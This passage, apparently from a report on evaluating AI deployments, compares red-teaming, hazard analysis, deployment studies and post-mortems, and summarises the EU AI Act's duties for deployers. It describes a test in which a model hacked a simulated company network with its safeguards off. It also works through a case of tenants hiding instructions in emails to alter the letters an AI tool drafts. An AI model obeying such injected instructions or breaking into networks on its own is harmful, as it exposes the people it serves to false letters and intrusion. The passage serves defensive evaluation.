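Ordinary use can also fail to reveal a model's most dangerous abilities, because hardly anyone asks it to use them. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a hardened simulated company network in all 12 attempts, with its safeguards off and no human help. A study of office workers using the model for letters and spreadsheets would not have shown this. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds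 that nobody was defending the network and that a set-up error gave the model a head start, so the result is not a forecast of attacks on real companies.

Such tests inform decisions that a company must make before it has seen a model in use. For example, it would want to know before release whether the model can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, which is one way to reach the "Critical" level in OpenAI's safety framework.

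Studies of deployments are slow by comparison. The Swedish study of AI scribes covered 18 months, and Penda's trial was too small to reliably detect a modest benefit to patients. By the time a large study ends, the developer may have replaced the model. Researchers also need an organisation willing to open its records, and organisations that agree may be better run than those that refuse. Repeating a study is hard because staff, managers and software change in the meantime.

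| | Red-teaming | Hazard analysis | Studies of a deployment in use | Inquiries and post-mortems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question asked | Can someone make the system misbehave? | How could this plan lead to harm? | What do people do with the system, and is it changing? | Why did the controls fail this time? |
| Evidence | Successful attacks and success rates | Unsafe control actions and tasks without owners | Logs, audits, observation and trials | Documents and interviews |
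| Repeatability | Good, if testers keep the attacks, settings and judge the same | Moderate, because teams draw different diagrams | Limited, because the workplace changes | Poor, because the event happened once |
| Cost | Days for a small exercise, far more for a realistic simulated network | An afternoon for a simple plan, months for a complex system | Low for existing logs, high for a trial | High, with many hours of staff time |
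| Timing | Before launch and after updates | As soon as there is a plan | During a pilot and after launch | After harm or a near miss |
| Blind spots | Workload, habits and reviewers who miss errors | How often each hazard occurs | Rare failures and skilled attackers | Failures that nobody noticed |

The costs are rough estimates, and a single figure can be misleading. For instance, Thesis9 reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest successful run used about $50 of computing, but that figure excludes the experts' work in designing the network.

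### Combining the methods in one deployment

The housing office could use all four approaches without a large research budget. Its tool reads emails from tenants and drafts replies, so a dishonest tenant could hide instructions in an email.

1. **Analyse the plan before buying.** The manager, an officer and someone from the finance team spend a day listing the outcomes they cannot accept, such as a letter that gives the wrong debt or reveals another tenant's details. They also decide who can switch the tool off.
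2. **Attack the tool.** The office hires testers and gives them that list as their goals. They record how many attempts they make at each one and keep every attack that works, so that the office can repeat them after an update.
3. **Try it with staff.** Officers work through a normal day's drafts, some of which contain planted errors. The office includes drafts that the testers' attacks altered, since these may be more convincing than the tool's ordinary mistakes.
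4. **Start with one team and keep measuring.** The manager tracks the number of drafts per officer and the share that officers approve without opening the case file. The office plants test drafts every month and decides in advance how many misses would lead it to pause the tool.
5. **Investigate failures and return to the plan.** If a wrong letter goes out, the office asks why each check missed it. It repeats the first three steps before using the tool for a new purpose, such as eviction notices.

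The second and third steps together give a result that neither could give alone. If hidden instructions changed the debt in 20% of attempts and officers missed half of the altered drafts, 10% of attempts would lead to a wrong letter. A tenant who sent ten such emails would have about a 65% chance of getting at least one wrong letter, if the attempts were independent. The red team's figure alone would overstate the risk from a single email, and an ordinary trial would probably contain no attack.

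The figures also help the office choose a remedy. It could pay the supplier to make the attack harder, or have the software insert the debt directly from the accounts so that the tool never writes it. The second option would protect tenants from both hidden instructions and tired officers. The office would still have to check that the accounts were correct.

### What the EU AI Act asks of deployers

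The European Union's AI Act places legal duties on developers of AI and on organisations that use it, which it calls *deployers*. Most of the deployers' oversight and monitoring duties apply only to systems the Act classes as high-risk. The European Commission's guide *AI Act* gives examples such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or helps decide who gets a loan. These duties would probably apply to a European housing office that used AI to help decide who receives a public benefit, but probably not to one that used it only to draft letters about dripping taps.

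The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duties. A deployer of a high-risk system must:

- follow the supplier's instructions for use;
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
- monitor the system, and suspend it and tell the supplier and the authorities if it may present a risk as the Act defines it;
- report serious incidents immediately;
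- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, where it controls them;
- tell workers and their representatives before using the system in the workplace.

These rules address some of the failures in the seven cases. An organisation that must suspend a risky system needs somebody with the power to do so, and Carlucci and colleagues could not find anyone with that power in AI companies' public plans. The requirement for "necessary support" could also help an officer whose caseload has doubled.

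However, Article 26 does not explicitly require a deployer to measure how many errors its reviewers catch. It bases monitoring on the supplier's instructions, which may cover the software's performance but not whether staff still open the case files. The minimum period for keeping logs is also short for studying drift. After seven months, an organisation that kept logs only for the minimum period would have none from the first weeks to compare with current practice.

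Deployers of any AI system, high-risk or not, have a separate duty to take measures to support their staff's *AI literacy*, roughly the knowledge needed to use AI sensibly. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) softened this duty when it amended the Act in July 2026. Deployers no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of literacy, and under the new text they need not guarantee any particular level for any individual.

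The same amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The European Parliament's *AI Act*, an official timeline, attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards, only one of which was ready by October 2026. The dates that now apply are:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The duty on AI literacy, which took its softer form in July 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | Deployers' duties for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and access to essential services |
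| 2 August 2028 | Deployers' duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as AI safety components |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities that were already in use before the rules applied |

Other high-risk systems already in use when the rules start to apply will be exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A private company could therefore use an old recruitment tool for years without following these rules, even if the staff meant to check its output have stopped reading it.
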